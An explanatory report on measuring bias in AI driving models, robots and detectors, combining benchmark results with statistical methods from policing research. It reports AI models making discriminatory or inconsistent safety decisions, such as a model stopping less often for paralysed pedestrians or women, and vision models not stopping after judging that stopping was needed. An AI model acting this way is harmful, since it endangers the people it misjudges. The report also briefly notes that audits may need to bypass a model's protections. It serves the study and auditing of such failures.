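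For the written half, they started with 23,812 street images, each with a single labelled pedestrian, from three driving datasets. They kept the 3,346 in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. A vision-language model described each scene in at most five sentences. The researchers then removed any mention of gender and dropped descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, leaving 3,157 scenes.

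The researchers described the pedestrian in each scene by gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth, or by two of these. They kept everything else the same, so the scenes form matched sets. Four language models decided whether the car should stop, and the researchers took each model's more probable answer as its decision.

| Model | Typical stop rate | Differences between pedestrians |
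|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (8 billion parameters) | About 70% | 10% for "paralysed"; 61% for women; 92% with no gender given |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | Nearly 100% | 95% for "paralysed"; at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
| Mistral (7 billion) | Nearly 100% | 98% for women and 97% for men; lower for some disability and age labels |
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | Nearly 100% | Most differences not significant; about 0.5 points between some religions |

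Qwen-3's result for paralysed pedestrians is alarming, but it may come from an apparent contradiction between the word "paralysed" and the scenes, which all describe somebody trying to cross. The model might have inferred that the person would not step into the road. That would still be a dangerous mistake, since many paralysed people use wheelchairs. This inference also wouldn't explain why Qwen-3 had some of its lowest stop rates for pedestrians described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD, neither of which prevents anyone from crossing a road.

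Qwen-3 also stopped for 92% of pedestrians with no stated gender but 61% of women. As in the police dispatch audit, some of that gap might come from mentioning the trait at all. The comparison between women and men is cleaner because both versions state a gender, and Qwen-3 stopped significantly less often for women than for men.

GPT-4o stopped only slightly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones. A gap of 0.5 percentage points is about 16 of the 3,157 scenes. Yoldas and colleagues used chi-square tests, which treat the two versions of a scene as unrelated. McNemar's test accounts for the pairing and could probably have detected even smaller gaps.

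However, a model that always stops would look fair and get a perfect score on the written test, because the pedestrian is about to cross in every scene. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4o judges everyone equally well or says "stop" whenever a prompt mentions a pedestrian. Adding scenes in which people wait for a bus or walk along the pavement would help distinguish these explanations. It would also let the tester count unnecessary stops, which are needed to calculate d′ and c for each group.

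Most of the models were small, partly because the researchers had limited computing power and partly because large models are hard to run inside a car. GPT-4o, the only large one, dates from 2024. The results therefore raise concern about small models that a carmaker might install, but they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers also did not test an actual driving system.

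During the preparation of the scenes, the vision-language model included the pedestrian's gender in 258 descriptions, although nobody had instructed it to. This may matter more for real cars, because some driving systems turn images into text before deciding what to do, and irrelevant identity cues could reach the planner by accident. Yoldas and colleagues suggest filtering out these cues. This would probably have helped Qwen-3, but Mistral stopped less often when the prompt gave no gender, so a developer should test the filter before relying on it.

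### Street images sorted by the model's guesses

For the second half of FairYield, the researchers showed vision-language models the original 23,812 images. They couldn't find photographs of the same street at the same moment with different pedestrians, so they used a test they call "self-consistency".

The model first judged whether the pedestrian intended to cross, and whether the car needed to stop for them to cross safely. The researchers kept the images for which it answered yes to both. They then asked it separately whether the car should stop, and what the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics were. They reasoned that its decision should not depend on who it thought the pedestrian was, because it had already judged that stopping was necessary in all these images.

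| Model | Typical stop rate | Largest reported differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL (8 billion parameters) | 30% | 35% for women and 28% for men |
| SPHINX (13 billion) | 15% | 20% for Black and Southeast Asian pedestrians; 10% for white, Hispanic and East Asian ones |
| Qwen-2.5-VL (7 billion) | 8% | 7% for "fair white" skin and 0% for dark skin |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion) | 1% | 50% for Indian pedestrians; under 4% for most others |

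Each model usually decided not to stop, even though it had just accepted that the pedestrian could not cross safely unless the car stopped. This inconsistency makes the models unfit to advise a car, whatever their biases.

The direction of the differences also varied between models. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped less for people it classified as having dark skin, as the field studies of drivers might lead us to expect, while SPHINX stopped more for people it classified as Black. Qwen-3-VL stopped more for women, but the text model Qwen-3 stopped less for them.

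#### Why different scenes can create a gap

The image test compares different photographs, so differences between the scenes could cause a gap. Suppose a model outputs "stop" for 10% of images with a nearby pedestrian and 2% of those with a distant one, regardless of skin tone. A distant figure is often just a dark shape, so the model may be more likely to label it "dark skin". If 60% of the people it labels light-skinned are near, compared with 20% of those it labels dark-skinned, it will stop for 6.8% of the first group and 3.6% of the second. The model would look biased even though skin tone had no effect on its decisions to stop.

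Asking the model first whether stopping is necessary only partly solves this. The answer is yes or no, so an urgent scene and a borderline one can both pass. This step can also hide bias, because if a model is less likely to recognise that Black pedestrians intend to cross, the step will remove many of those images before the comparison begins.

Some rates may also be unreliable because the groups are small. LLaVA-NeXT's 50% stop rate for Indian pedestrians may come from only a handful of images. SPHINX also had its highest rate for Indian pedestrians, at 21%, but the difference was not statistically significant, possibly because it had labelled few people as Indian.

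Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the image test is less robust than the written one and that the scene may influence it. They also point out that a gap concerns people the model *predicts* are in a group, who may not actually belong to it.

GPT-4o refused to guess people's characteristics, so the researchers left it out of this half. They conclude that some audits may require testers to bypass a model's protections. A simpler solution is to have people label the photographs. The audited model would then only have to decide whether to stop, and every model would be tested on the same groups. Human labels can also be wrong, but they would not depend on the model under test.

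### Changing only the face

Editing photographs gives a tester much better control. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 photographs of people at work in six occupations and used an image-editing model to make ten versions of each, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. The background, clothes, pose and lighting stayed the same. A check found that 97.9% of the 480 resulting images showed the intended race and gender.

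REFLECT is the benchmark built on these images. In one task, the researchers showed a model two versions of the same photograph and asked it to choose who earned more, who was better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable approaching. They asked each question in both orders and kept the answer only if the model chose the same person twice. This removed 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because models refused to answer.

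The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the people they would be more comfortable approaching. The strength of the preference also depended on the question. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one group was nearly certain to be chosen in 79% of the pairings between groups when the question was about income, but in only 3% when it was about approachability.

REFLECT also includes a salary test, which is useful because forced choices like these can exaggerate small preferences. Each model read a short biography, saw one of the edited portraits and recommended a salary in dollars. Even when the biography and the rest of the photograph stayed the same, some models recommended noticeably lower salaries for chief executives who were not white. The gaps in other occupations were often smaller or reversed.

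Chen and colleagues also compared their edited images with VisBias, a benchmark of ordinary photographs. For each group, they scored how far Gemini's answers differed from its answers overall, with zero meaning no difference. On salaries, the score for Black people was 19.4 with the ordinary photographs and 3.9 with the edited images. For Middle Eastern people, the scores were 25.8 and 2.1. But on education, the score for Black people was higher with the edited images (4.9, against 2.5). Uncontrolled photographs can therefore make a disparity look either larger or smaller. The two benchmarks use different source photographs, so we can't attribute the whole change to the editing.

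REFLECT shows how to fix FairYield's image test. A tester could take one street photograph, edit only the pedestrian's skin and face, and ask whether the car should stop. This would be harder than editing portraits, because pedestrians are often small and partly hidden, and some identities require larger changes. For example, adding a wheelchair changes a person's outline and the way they move.

Editing can also introduce unintended changes, such as making one version look slightly older or angrier, and the model might respond to those. Chen and colleagues ran several checks for this but still describe their results as disparities under this editing method, rather than the pure effect of race. The models they tested only judged people and took no action toward them, and the questions have no correct answers, so the results are useful mainly as evidence that the method works.

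### Changing only a moving figure's skin tone

Tests of a guard robot need video because the robot has to understand what people are doing, and a photograph can't show whether a man is putting something into his pocket or taking it out. A computer can render the same movement with different skin tones, which avoids the small differences in how any two actors move.

In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) tested whether a person's skin tone affects how well models recognize actions. They used ten recorded movements for each of 20 actions, such as jogging, drinking and cartwheeling. They gave the figure each of seven skin tones while keeping its body, clothes, movement and surroundings the same. Five models trained on real videos then had to name the action. Two of them performed little better than chance, so the researchers left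 them out of the skin tone comparison.

For each pair of skin tones, they calculated how often the model's answer changed:

divergence rate = number of movements given different labels / total number of movements

All three remaining models sometimes changed their answers. In one example, a model correctly labelled a cartwheel when the figure had light skin but called it capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the skin was darker. The most accurate model, TC-CLIP, also changed its answers most often.

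The researchers then tested whether some pairs of skin tones produced more changes than others. Several did, but few of these differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. This offers limited reassurance, because the test only detects pairs that differ from the others and could miss a model that often changed its answers for every pair. The test also counts a change from right to wrong the same as a change from wrong to right. Comparing the models' accuracy for each skin tone would show more directly whether any group is worse off.

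Even a harmless change to the pixels can alter a model's answer when two actions are nearly tied. To measure how much of the divergence this causes, a tester could change the shade of the figure's shirt by a similar amount and count how often the answer changes. That rate would serve as a noise floor for models that always give the same answer to the same video.

Rendered figures would also allow a nearly perfect version of the shoot-or-don't-shoot task. A renderer could show the same man making the same movement, with any of seven skin tones and either a gun or a phone in his hand.

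### Pedestrians the car doesn't detect

FairYield's written test includes the pedestrian in the scene description, but a real car has to detect the person first. Researchers measure detection failures with the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find.

According to *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), earlier studies found that detectors miss children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin. The paper compares miss rates for different groups across eight detectors, five of them designed for pedestrians, and examines how pose and obstructions contribute to the gaps.

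A higher miss rate for one group is normally a failure of sensitivity. A detector's false alarms, such as shadows and lamp posts mistaken for people, don't belong to any racial or age group. If the detector applies one threshold to everything and still misses more children, it must be getting weaker evidence from images of children. As with group C in the lobby, a better camera or more training images would help more than a lower threshold, which would also make the car brake for more shadows.

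Children are shorter than adults, so they fill less of the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* therefore also examines whether gaps between groups remain after accounting for a pedestrian's height in the picture, which helps engineers find the cause. If the gap disappears, a sharper camera may be enough, and if it remains, the training data may be at fault. But the adjusted figure shouldn't replace the original in a safety report, since a car that misses children because they are small still puts them in more danger.

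Detection gaps and decision gaps also combine. Suppose a car detects 95% of pedestrians from group A and 90% from group B, then stops for 98% of the detected pedestrians from A and 96% of those from B. It will stop for about 93% of all pedestrians from A and 86% from B. Someone who tested only the decision would find a gap of two points, but the overall gap is about seven.

### Models that output movements directly

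No published test appears to have examined whether a model that outputs movements directly acts differently toward people of different groups. The closest test, *RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), involves objects. It had simulated robot arms pick up objects in 141 colours, seen from a range of camera positions and distances, and changed one factor at a time. One of the systems was π0, a vision-language-action model that produces continuous movements, and the others used a vision-language model as a planner.

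All the systems did better with strong colours such as red than with greys and whites. Liu and colleagues measured the effect with a "bias coefficient", the standard deviation of the success rate across colours divided by its average. The coefficient was 38% for π0 and, for a planner-based system called MOKA, 135% to 139% depending on the model it used.

These numbers are noisy because the researchers ran each task only five times. π0 succeeded in 54% of its attempts in the colour test. If every attempt had a 54% chance of success whatever the colour, the success rate over five attempts would have a standard deviation of √(0.54 × 0.46 / 5), or about 0.22. Dividing by 0.54 gives a coefficient of about 41%, slightly higher than the one measured for π0. The measured coefficient is therefore no evidence that colour affected π0. The lower success rates for greys and whites are better evidence,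 because all the systems shared this pattern.

Camera position made a larger difference and also changed how much the colours mattered. An auditor who tests a robot's response to skin tone from only one angle could therefore miss a disparity that appears from another.

The results with coloured blocks don't show that π0 would treat people differently by skin tone, but the design would be easy to adapt to test this. A simulated robot could hand a cup to a person whose skin tone, age or wheelchair use varies while everything else stays the same. The tester could record how close the arm comes, how fast it moves, how long it pauses and whether the person receives the cup.

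### Household safety tests without people

Several benchmarks test whether embodied agents behave safely, so they might be a place to look for discrimination. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts models in charge of a simulated household robot in 161 scenarios with 388 hazards, such as a stove left on after cooking or a dirty plate that the robot is about to put food on. With only a general safety reminder, GPT-4o completed 81% of the tasks but only 34% safely.

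The hazards in IS-Bench come from objects and the robot's own actions. Lu and colleagues note that the simulation leaves out human users' activities. Because there are no people in the house, the test can't vary anyone's identity, so a good score is no evidence that a robot would protect everyone equally.

IS-Bench's scoring method would still be useful in an identity audit, though. Earlier benchmarks often checked only the final state. IS-Bench checks safety before or after each risky step, because a robot that wipes a plate after putting an apple on it leaves a clean plate but a contaminated apple. Similarly, a guard robot might block one visitor for ten minutes and let another walk straight through. Both visitors would end up inside the building, so checking only the final state would reveal no difference.

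A tester could add people to such a benchmark by placing a child, an older person or a wheelchair user near the same hot stove and counting how often the robot deals with the hazard in time in each case. Some differences in the results would be justified, since a small child needs more protection.

### From simulation to a real robot

Hundt and colleagues ran their experiment only in simulation, following a safety engineering rule that a system that fails in simulation must be fixed before anyone tests it in the real world. The failure in simulation is a good reason not to deploy the robot, but it doesn't show how large the disparities would be on a physical one.

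A simulation can underestimate disparities. Băltărețu and colleagues lit all their figures uniformly, whereas a lobby at night may have one bright lamp and several dark corners. If the camera sets its exposure for the lamp, it may lose detail in darker faces. A simulation can also overestimate disparities, for example if the rendered skin looks unnatural in some tones. A real person who sees a robot approaching too fast will step back, which changes what the robot does next.

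Liu and colleagues suggest comparing simulated results with real performance. An auditor could choose a few dozen matched scenarios, some that showed large disparities in simulation and some that showed none, and run them on the real machine. If the real disparities match the simulated ones, the much larger simulated test becomes more credible. Using mannequins with interchangeable skin in the real tests would be safer than using actors, and the mannequins would stand in the same place each time.

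Physical tests are slow, but they need fewer trials when the outcome is a measurement rather than a rare error. Suppose the distance at which a robot stops from a person varies with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The number of trials per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 cm is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/10)² ≈ 63

A team could run that many trials in a day or two. Detecting rare errors, such as wrongful detentions, can take thousands of trials per group, which is practical only in simulation. So the auditor could use the real robot to check distances, speeds and braking times, and the simulator to look for rare errors.

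## Records of real encounters

After a year in the lobby, the guard robot will have a log of everyone it stopped. Unlike the tests described so far, the log covers real people and real consequences. But it leaves out everyone the robot let pass, so nobody can work out from it how often the robot stopped people from each group. Researchers who study the police have the same problem and have argued about it for years.

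### The missing denominator

Suppose the robot wrongly stops 10 of the 1,000 harmless people from group A who cross the lobby, and 5 of the 100 from group B. A harmless person from B is then five times as likely to be stopped as one from A (5% versus 1%), even though two thirds of the people wrongly stopped are from A. A log of stops is not enough to calculate these rates, because it doesn't include the number of harmless people from each group who crossed the lobby.

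*Officer characteristics and racial disparities in fatal officer-involved shootings* (Johnson, Tress and colleagues, 2019), published in PNAS, has this gap. The team, which included Cesario, the critic of laboratory shooting tasks, analysed 917 fatal shootings by American police in 2015. About 26% of the people police killed that year were Black, compared with 12% of the population. But when researchers compare shootings with each group's share of violent crime instead, the disparity often disappears or reverses. The team hoped to avoid the argument over which comparison to use by predicting the race of the person shot from facts about the officers, the person and the county.

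After these adjustments, the person shot was much less likely to be Black than white, with an odds ratio of 0.15. The paper concluded that there was no overall disparity against Black people, and that white officers were no more likely than other officers to shoot minority civilians.

Knox and Mummolo, in *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence*, a letter that PNAS published in January 2020, pointed out that the data could not support either conclusion, because every case was a shooting. They used Bayes' rule to show what was missing. For officers of a given race:

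P(shot | minority) = P(minority | shot) × P(shot) / P(minority)

The 2019 paper estimated only the first term on the right. In the lobby log, a third of the people wrongly stopped are from B. To get B's risk, we also need the overall rate of wrongful stops (15 in 1,100, or 1.4%) and B's share of harmless visitors (100 in 1,100, or 9.1%). B's risk is then ⅓ × 1.4% / 9.1%, or 5%.

The overall rate of wrongful stops matters when comparing two decision-makers. Suppose two robots patrol identical crowds, and 30% of the people each one wrongly stops are from B. If the first robot wrongly stops 10 people per 1,000 and the second wrongly stops 30, people from B are three times as likely to be wrongly stopped by the second, even though the two logs look equally fair. Adding crime rates to the model doesn't help, because they don't measure how often each robot wrongly stops people.

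#### The retraction

PNAS initially rejected this critique and accepted it only on appeal, according to Princeton SPIA's *Research Briefs* (2020). The original researchers conceded that the data did not support their claim about white officers but maintained that their findings largely stood. They then published a correction, which critics called an "opaque half measure", according to Retraction Watch's *A study finding no evidence of racial bias in police shootings earns a correction* (2020).

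In July 2020, Cesario and Johnson asked the journal to retract the paper. In *Statement on the retraction* (2020), they wrote that they had been careless in describing what the data could show, and that people had misused the article to argue that Black and white Americans were equally likely to be shot. They still considered their method valid for the narrower question of who was among the dead. Their first statement cited articles by the conservative commentator Heather Mac Donald. According to Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race not due to “‘mob’ pressure”* (2020), they removed the references to her after some readers blamed political pressure for the retraction, and they denied that politics had played any part.

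Misuse by others is only part of the explanation, because the claim about white officers appeared in the paper's own summary. Replication Index also criticised this paper, among others, for leaving out the Milwaukee simulator results.

#### Choosing the right denominator

The argument over whether to use population or crime rates as the denominator continued after the retraction. For wrongful stops, an auditor instead needs the number of harmless people from each group whom the robot met. A group's share of violent crime is a poor denominator for mistakes about unarmed people, because only harmless people can be the victims of a false alarm. Population is unsuitable too because, as Cesario argued, some groups may meet the police more often than others. Cesario and Johnson raised a similar problem with data on American policing, which has no complete national database of encounters with and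 without force.

The numerator can also be incomplete. *Factors associated with police shooting mortality* (Nix and Shjarback, 2021) found that 45% of the people whom police shot and injured in four states survived. The disparity between Black and white people was larger in these nonfatal shootings than in the fatal ones, so counting only deaths hides part of it. Similarly, a robot company that counted only injuries could miss a disparity in less serious harm.

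National averages may also hide large differences between places. Neil, Bushway and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and ethnic disparities in fatal police shootings*, found that the Black–white disparity in death rates varies by an order of magnitude across American states. A company with robots in many buildings should therefore publish its results for each type of site.

### How stop records can hide bias

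A log of stops can be badly misleading even about how the robot treats people once it has stopped them, a question it seems better suited to answer. In the next table, two groups behave identically. The robot stops everyone who is aggressive, but it stops people who are merely lingering only if they are from B. It then calls the police on 40% of the aggressive people it stops and 10% of the lingering ones, whatever their group.

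| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who cross the lobby | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Aggressive people stopped | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Lingering people stopped | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Total stops in the log | 50 | 150 |
| Calls to the police | 20 | 30 |
| Calls per 100 stops | 40 | 20 |
| Calls per 1,000 people | 20 | 30 |

People from B are 50% more likely than people from A to have the robot call the police on them. But the log shows twice as many police calls per stop for people from A, because the robot unfairly stopped many harmless people from B, which lowered B's rate.

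Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, analysed this problem and derived a correction. Let ρ be the share of B's stops that would not have happened if the person had been from A. Those people would have faced no police call at all, so A's rate is the right comparison only for the remaining share, 1 − ρ. The excess rate of police calls among stopped people from B is therefore:

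excess = rate for B − (1 − ρ) × rate for A

In the table, ρ is 100/150, or two thirds. The excess is 20% − ⅓ × 40%, or about 6.7%. The robot called the police on 10 lingering people out of the 150 people stopped, which is the same share.

Knox and colleagues applied the correction to about five million records of New York police stops from 2003 to 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had earlier used the same data to study bias in the use of force. Two previous studies, using different methods, implied that about a third of the stops of Black people would not have happened if the person had been white. The correction raised the share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that appeared discriminatory from about 10% to 39%. A *Corrigendum* (2026) fixed a coding error, which slightly changed some of Knox and colleagues' other estimates.

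The 39% depends heavily on ρ, which can't be estimated from the stop records because almost any value would fit them. The method also assumes that the police record all uses of force, that they never stop a white person whom they would have let pass if Black, and that they meet people of each race in similar circumstances once the analysis accounts for the recorded details. Knox and colleagues state these assumptions and accept that some are hard to check. Their corrected figure is still an estimate, but it is better than one that assumes no bias in stops.

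#### When a second decision can be studied alone

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that researchers can measure bias in a decision even if the people subject to it were selected in a biased way. Their main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people whom the police have arrested. The police may have discriminated, but the prosecutor sees only a written file. If researchers have everything in the file, they can compare people whose files are alike except for race to measure the prosecutor's bias. They can't use this comparison to measure the combined effect of biased arrests and biased charges.

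Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied that the approach fails when the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force. The officer's mood or suspicion can influence both decisions but rarely appears in the records. The approach would then work only if separate errors canceled exactly. Gaebler and colleagues also describe the use of force by a single officer as a hard case, so the two sides disagree less about policing than they appear to.

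A robot is like the single officer in that the same software may make both decisions. But its operator can save everything that went into the second decision, including the camera images, the prompt and any notes the planner made during the stop. An auditor can then replay a real encounter with only the identity cue changed, which nobody can do with a police officer. The auditor also needs to check the saved notes. If the planner wrote "suspicious" because of someone's name, changing the name but keeping the note would hide part of the bias.

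#### Selection can exaggerate bias too

Stop records can also overstate discrimination. *bias both ways*, an online note on the dispute, gives a hypothetical example in which some officers stop people often but rarely use force, while others make fewer stops but are violent, especially towards minorities. Among the people these officers stop, force is 28 percentage points more common for minorities, but the true effect of race is 26 points.

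This contradicts the New York result only because it breaks one of that result's assumptions. Knox and colleagues assume that stops made because of race are no more likely to lead to force than stops that would have happened anyway. That seems reasonable if most biased stops are over trivial behaviour, but less so if the most violent officers are also the most biased in whom they stop. A robot company could face a similar problem if it ran some robots on an aggressive setting, so its log should record each robot's setting.

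#### Correcting a ratio with outside data

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, offer another correction, which doesn't require ρ. It multiplies the ratio of the two groups' rates in the stop records by a "bias factor":

true risk ratio = ratio among stops × (odds that a stop involves B) / (odds that an encounter involves B)

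In the lobby, the ratio among stops is 20/40, or 0.5. B accounts for 150 stops and A for 50, so the odds that a stop involves B are 3 to 1. The two groups cross the lobby equally often, so the odds that an encounter involves B are 1 to 1. The result is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, the correct ratio of 30 to 20.

For New York, the ratio of force against Black people to force against white people was 1.29 among recorded stops. The corrected ratio was 13.6 when encounters were estimated from census survey data for the New York metropolitan area, and 32.3 when they were estimated from a national survey of people's contacts with the police. The result therefore depends heavily on the outside data. Neither survey records how often the police see people of each race, and census figures can misrepresent who is in a place. Central Park had 25 recorded residents, but most people the police meet there presumably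 live elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues call the data crude approximations and warn that they could not adjust for visible behaviour linked to both race and crime. The results are good evidence that ignoring selection can matter a great deal, but neither 13.6 nor 32.3 should count as a measurement of police bias.

### Counting every car that passes

Knox and colleagues recommend collecting data from before anyone makes a decision. In their proposed study, highway cameras would record a random sample of all passing cars, and researchers would use number plates to find out which ones the police stopped, ticketed or searched. Because the sample would include cars the police did not stop, researchers could calculate how often each outcome occurred.

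Field experiments on pedestrians have used a similar approach on a small scale. In *Racial bias in driver yielding behavior at crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015), three Black men and three white men in similar clothes tried to cross a road in Portland, Oregon, at a marked crossing without traffic lights. In 88 attempts involving 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men before one stopped, and the Black men waited 32% longer. The researchers started recording before the drivers decided whether to stop, so the data include drivers who stopped at once.

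The main weakness is that each group had only three men, so the groups may also differ in posture, height or how confidently the men approached the kerb. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (Coughenour, Clark and colleagues, 2017) used even fewer pedestrians, one Black woman and one white woman in Las Vegas. At a crossing in a richer neighbourhood, more drivers went through while the Black woman was already in the road than while the white woman was. With one woman of each race, the study can't separate the effect of race from that of any other difference between the two women.

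These experiments prompted the FairYield benchmark, but no one appears to have published a version of them with real driverless cars. A fairly simple test would have consenting volunteers from several groups take turns at one crossing in random order, wearing the same clothes and starting from the same spot. They would show that they wanted to cross but step out only once the car had stopped. Observers would record whether the first driverless car stopped, how far away it began to brake and how long the volunteer waited. They could also record human drivers at the same crossing to see whether the software does better or worse.

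Driverless cars have an advantage as subjects because all the cars in a fleet can run the same software, so repeated crossings measure a single driver more and more precisely. In Portland, each human driver was a different decision-maker. But more crossings can't make up for having few volunteers. If waits varied between people of the same group with a standard deviation of half a second, because of posture or height, the difference between two groups of three volunteers would have a standard error of at least 0.4 seconds, however often they crossed. With 20 volunteers per group, the minimum would be 0.16 seconds.

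### Safety records for driverless cars

Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The company has published separate results for some types of road user, such as pedestrians and cyclists, but does not appear to have published any breakdown by the race, skin tone, age or disability of the people outside the car.

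The overall figure is good news about safety, but we can't tell from it whether everyone benefits equally. For example, if human drivers put two groups at equal risk, and driverless cars reduced injury crashes by 85% for a group that makes up 88% of the people at risk and by 60% for the other 12%, the overall reduction would be 82%. Both groups would be safer than before, but the smaller group would face almost three times the risk of the larger one.

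Adding race to the crash reports would only partly solve this. Crashes per mile driven is a sensible measure overall, but not for comparing groups, since a car may drive many miles through areas where few members of a particular group walk. The company would need to estimate how many pedestrians from each group its cars met. Serious crashes may also be too rare to compare. If a group made up 30% of the pedestrians encountered, chance alone would make it at least 12 of 30 injured pedestrians (40%) about one time in six.

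Late braking and unnecessarily close passes happen more often than crashes, so they would provide better evidence of a small disparity. Driverless cars already measure distances and speeds in order to drive, so these events would be much easier to study than with human drivers.

### The gun alert in Baltimore County

The crisp-packet false alarm mentioned earlier happened in October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, and the student police handcuffed is Black. Several people made decisions between the alert and the handcuffing, though many headlines blamed the AI.

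A reviewer at Omnilert, the company that makes the detector, looked at the flagged image and passed it to the school district. The district's safety team found no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal, who had missed the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called for more police. The officers who arrived decided to approach the student with guns drawn, handcuff him and search him.

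The AI raised a false alarm, but it did not decide to send armed police. Human review caught the mistake, but the police came anyway. The case is strong evidence that human review of an alert isn't enough if the result doesn't reach everyone who might act on the alert.

A single false alarm like this one can't show how accurate the detector is, or whether it would have flagged the same packet in a white student's hand. Anyone with the original video could test for a difference by race by changing only the student's skin tone and running the detector again. The test would need to include many other students and objects, since one packet at one angle may be unusual. Even if the detector treated students alike, race could still have affected the decisions of the reviewers, the principal and the police, which testing the software wouldn't reveal.

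News reports are also a biased sample of false alarms. This one became known because it ended with a teenager in handcuffs. Reporters are unlikely to hear about an alert that staff dismiss without anyone calling the police. Collecting more stories like this one would therefore create the same problem as in the 2019 shooting study, which included only cases that had ended badly.

### What an operator would have to record

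Knox stresses the need to measure every stage of policing, from where officers go to whom they contact, detain and harm. Records of the guard robot would therefore need to cover much more than its stops.

| Data to keep | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Where and when the robot patrols | To see whether some groups meet it more often |
| Everyone it meets, including people it ignores | To provide the denominator |
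| The apparent group of each person in a random sample | To estimate rates for each group |
| Images, prompts, notes and alerts the robot received | To compare similar encounters and replay them |
| Each step it took, with the probabilities of the alternatives | To find where a disparity begins |
| Human reviews, overrides and cancelled alerts | To separate human decisions from the robot's |
| Whether the person was an intruder, and any harm or delay | To count hits and false alarms |
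| Software version and settings | To detect changes after an update |

If the robot writes an entry only when it detects someone, even this log will omit the people the robot fails to detect, just as police stop records omit the people police ignore. For a self-driving car, the undetected people may be the pedestrians in most danger. A separate camera, or human review of randomly chosen footage, would help to find them.

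Missed intruders are also hard to count, because an intruder whom the robot lets pass may never be caught. The operator could check a random sample of the people the robot let through against the building's entry records. Without a check like this, real-world data will reveal false alarms better than misses.

Traffic researchers also compare police stops in daylight with stops after dark, when officers are less able to see a driver's race. A robot's operator could run a more direct version by hiding names and blurring faces in a random share of encounters. If the gap in stop rates between groups shrank, the hidden cues were probably contributing to it. The operator would have to check that the blurring didn't also make the robot worse at recognising intruders.

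#### The privacy cost

A file that records the race or disability of everyone who enters a building could enable the discrimination it was meant to detect. An employer might use it to monitor certain workers, the police might ask for it, and a hacker might publish it. Most of the people in it would be recorded without their consent. Knox and colleagues accept that recording every encounter may raise ethical concerns.

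The operator doesn't need to label everybody. If 500,000 people pass the robot each year and 10% are from group B, reviewers can estimate B's share to within about 0.8 percentage points by labelling a random 5,000 of them. They would also need to label the people the robot stopped. An outside auditor could do the labelling, keep only the totals and delete the images, so that the company never holds a file of individuals' identities.

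Reviewers' labels will sometimes differ from how people describe themselves. This matters less for measuring direct discrimination, because the robot responds to how a person appears. But random labeling mistakes make disparities look smaller. If the groups are the same size and reviewers mislabel 10% of each, a true gap of 5 percentage points will look like 4.

Random sampling works less well for small groups. If one visitor in 200 uses a wheelchair, a sample of 5,000 will include only about 25 wheelchair users. In a small building, even the totals could identify someone. Staged tests with paid volunteers would provide more evidence about how the robot treats wheelchair users, without recording the disabilities of people on their way to work.
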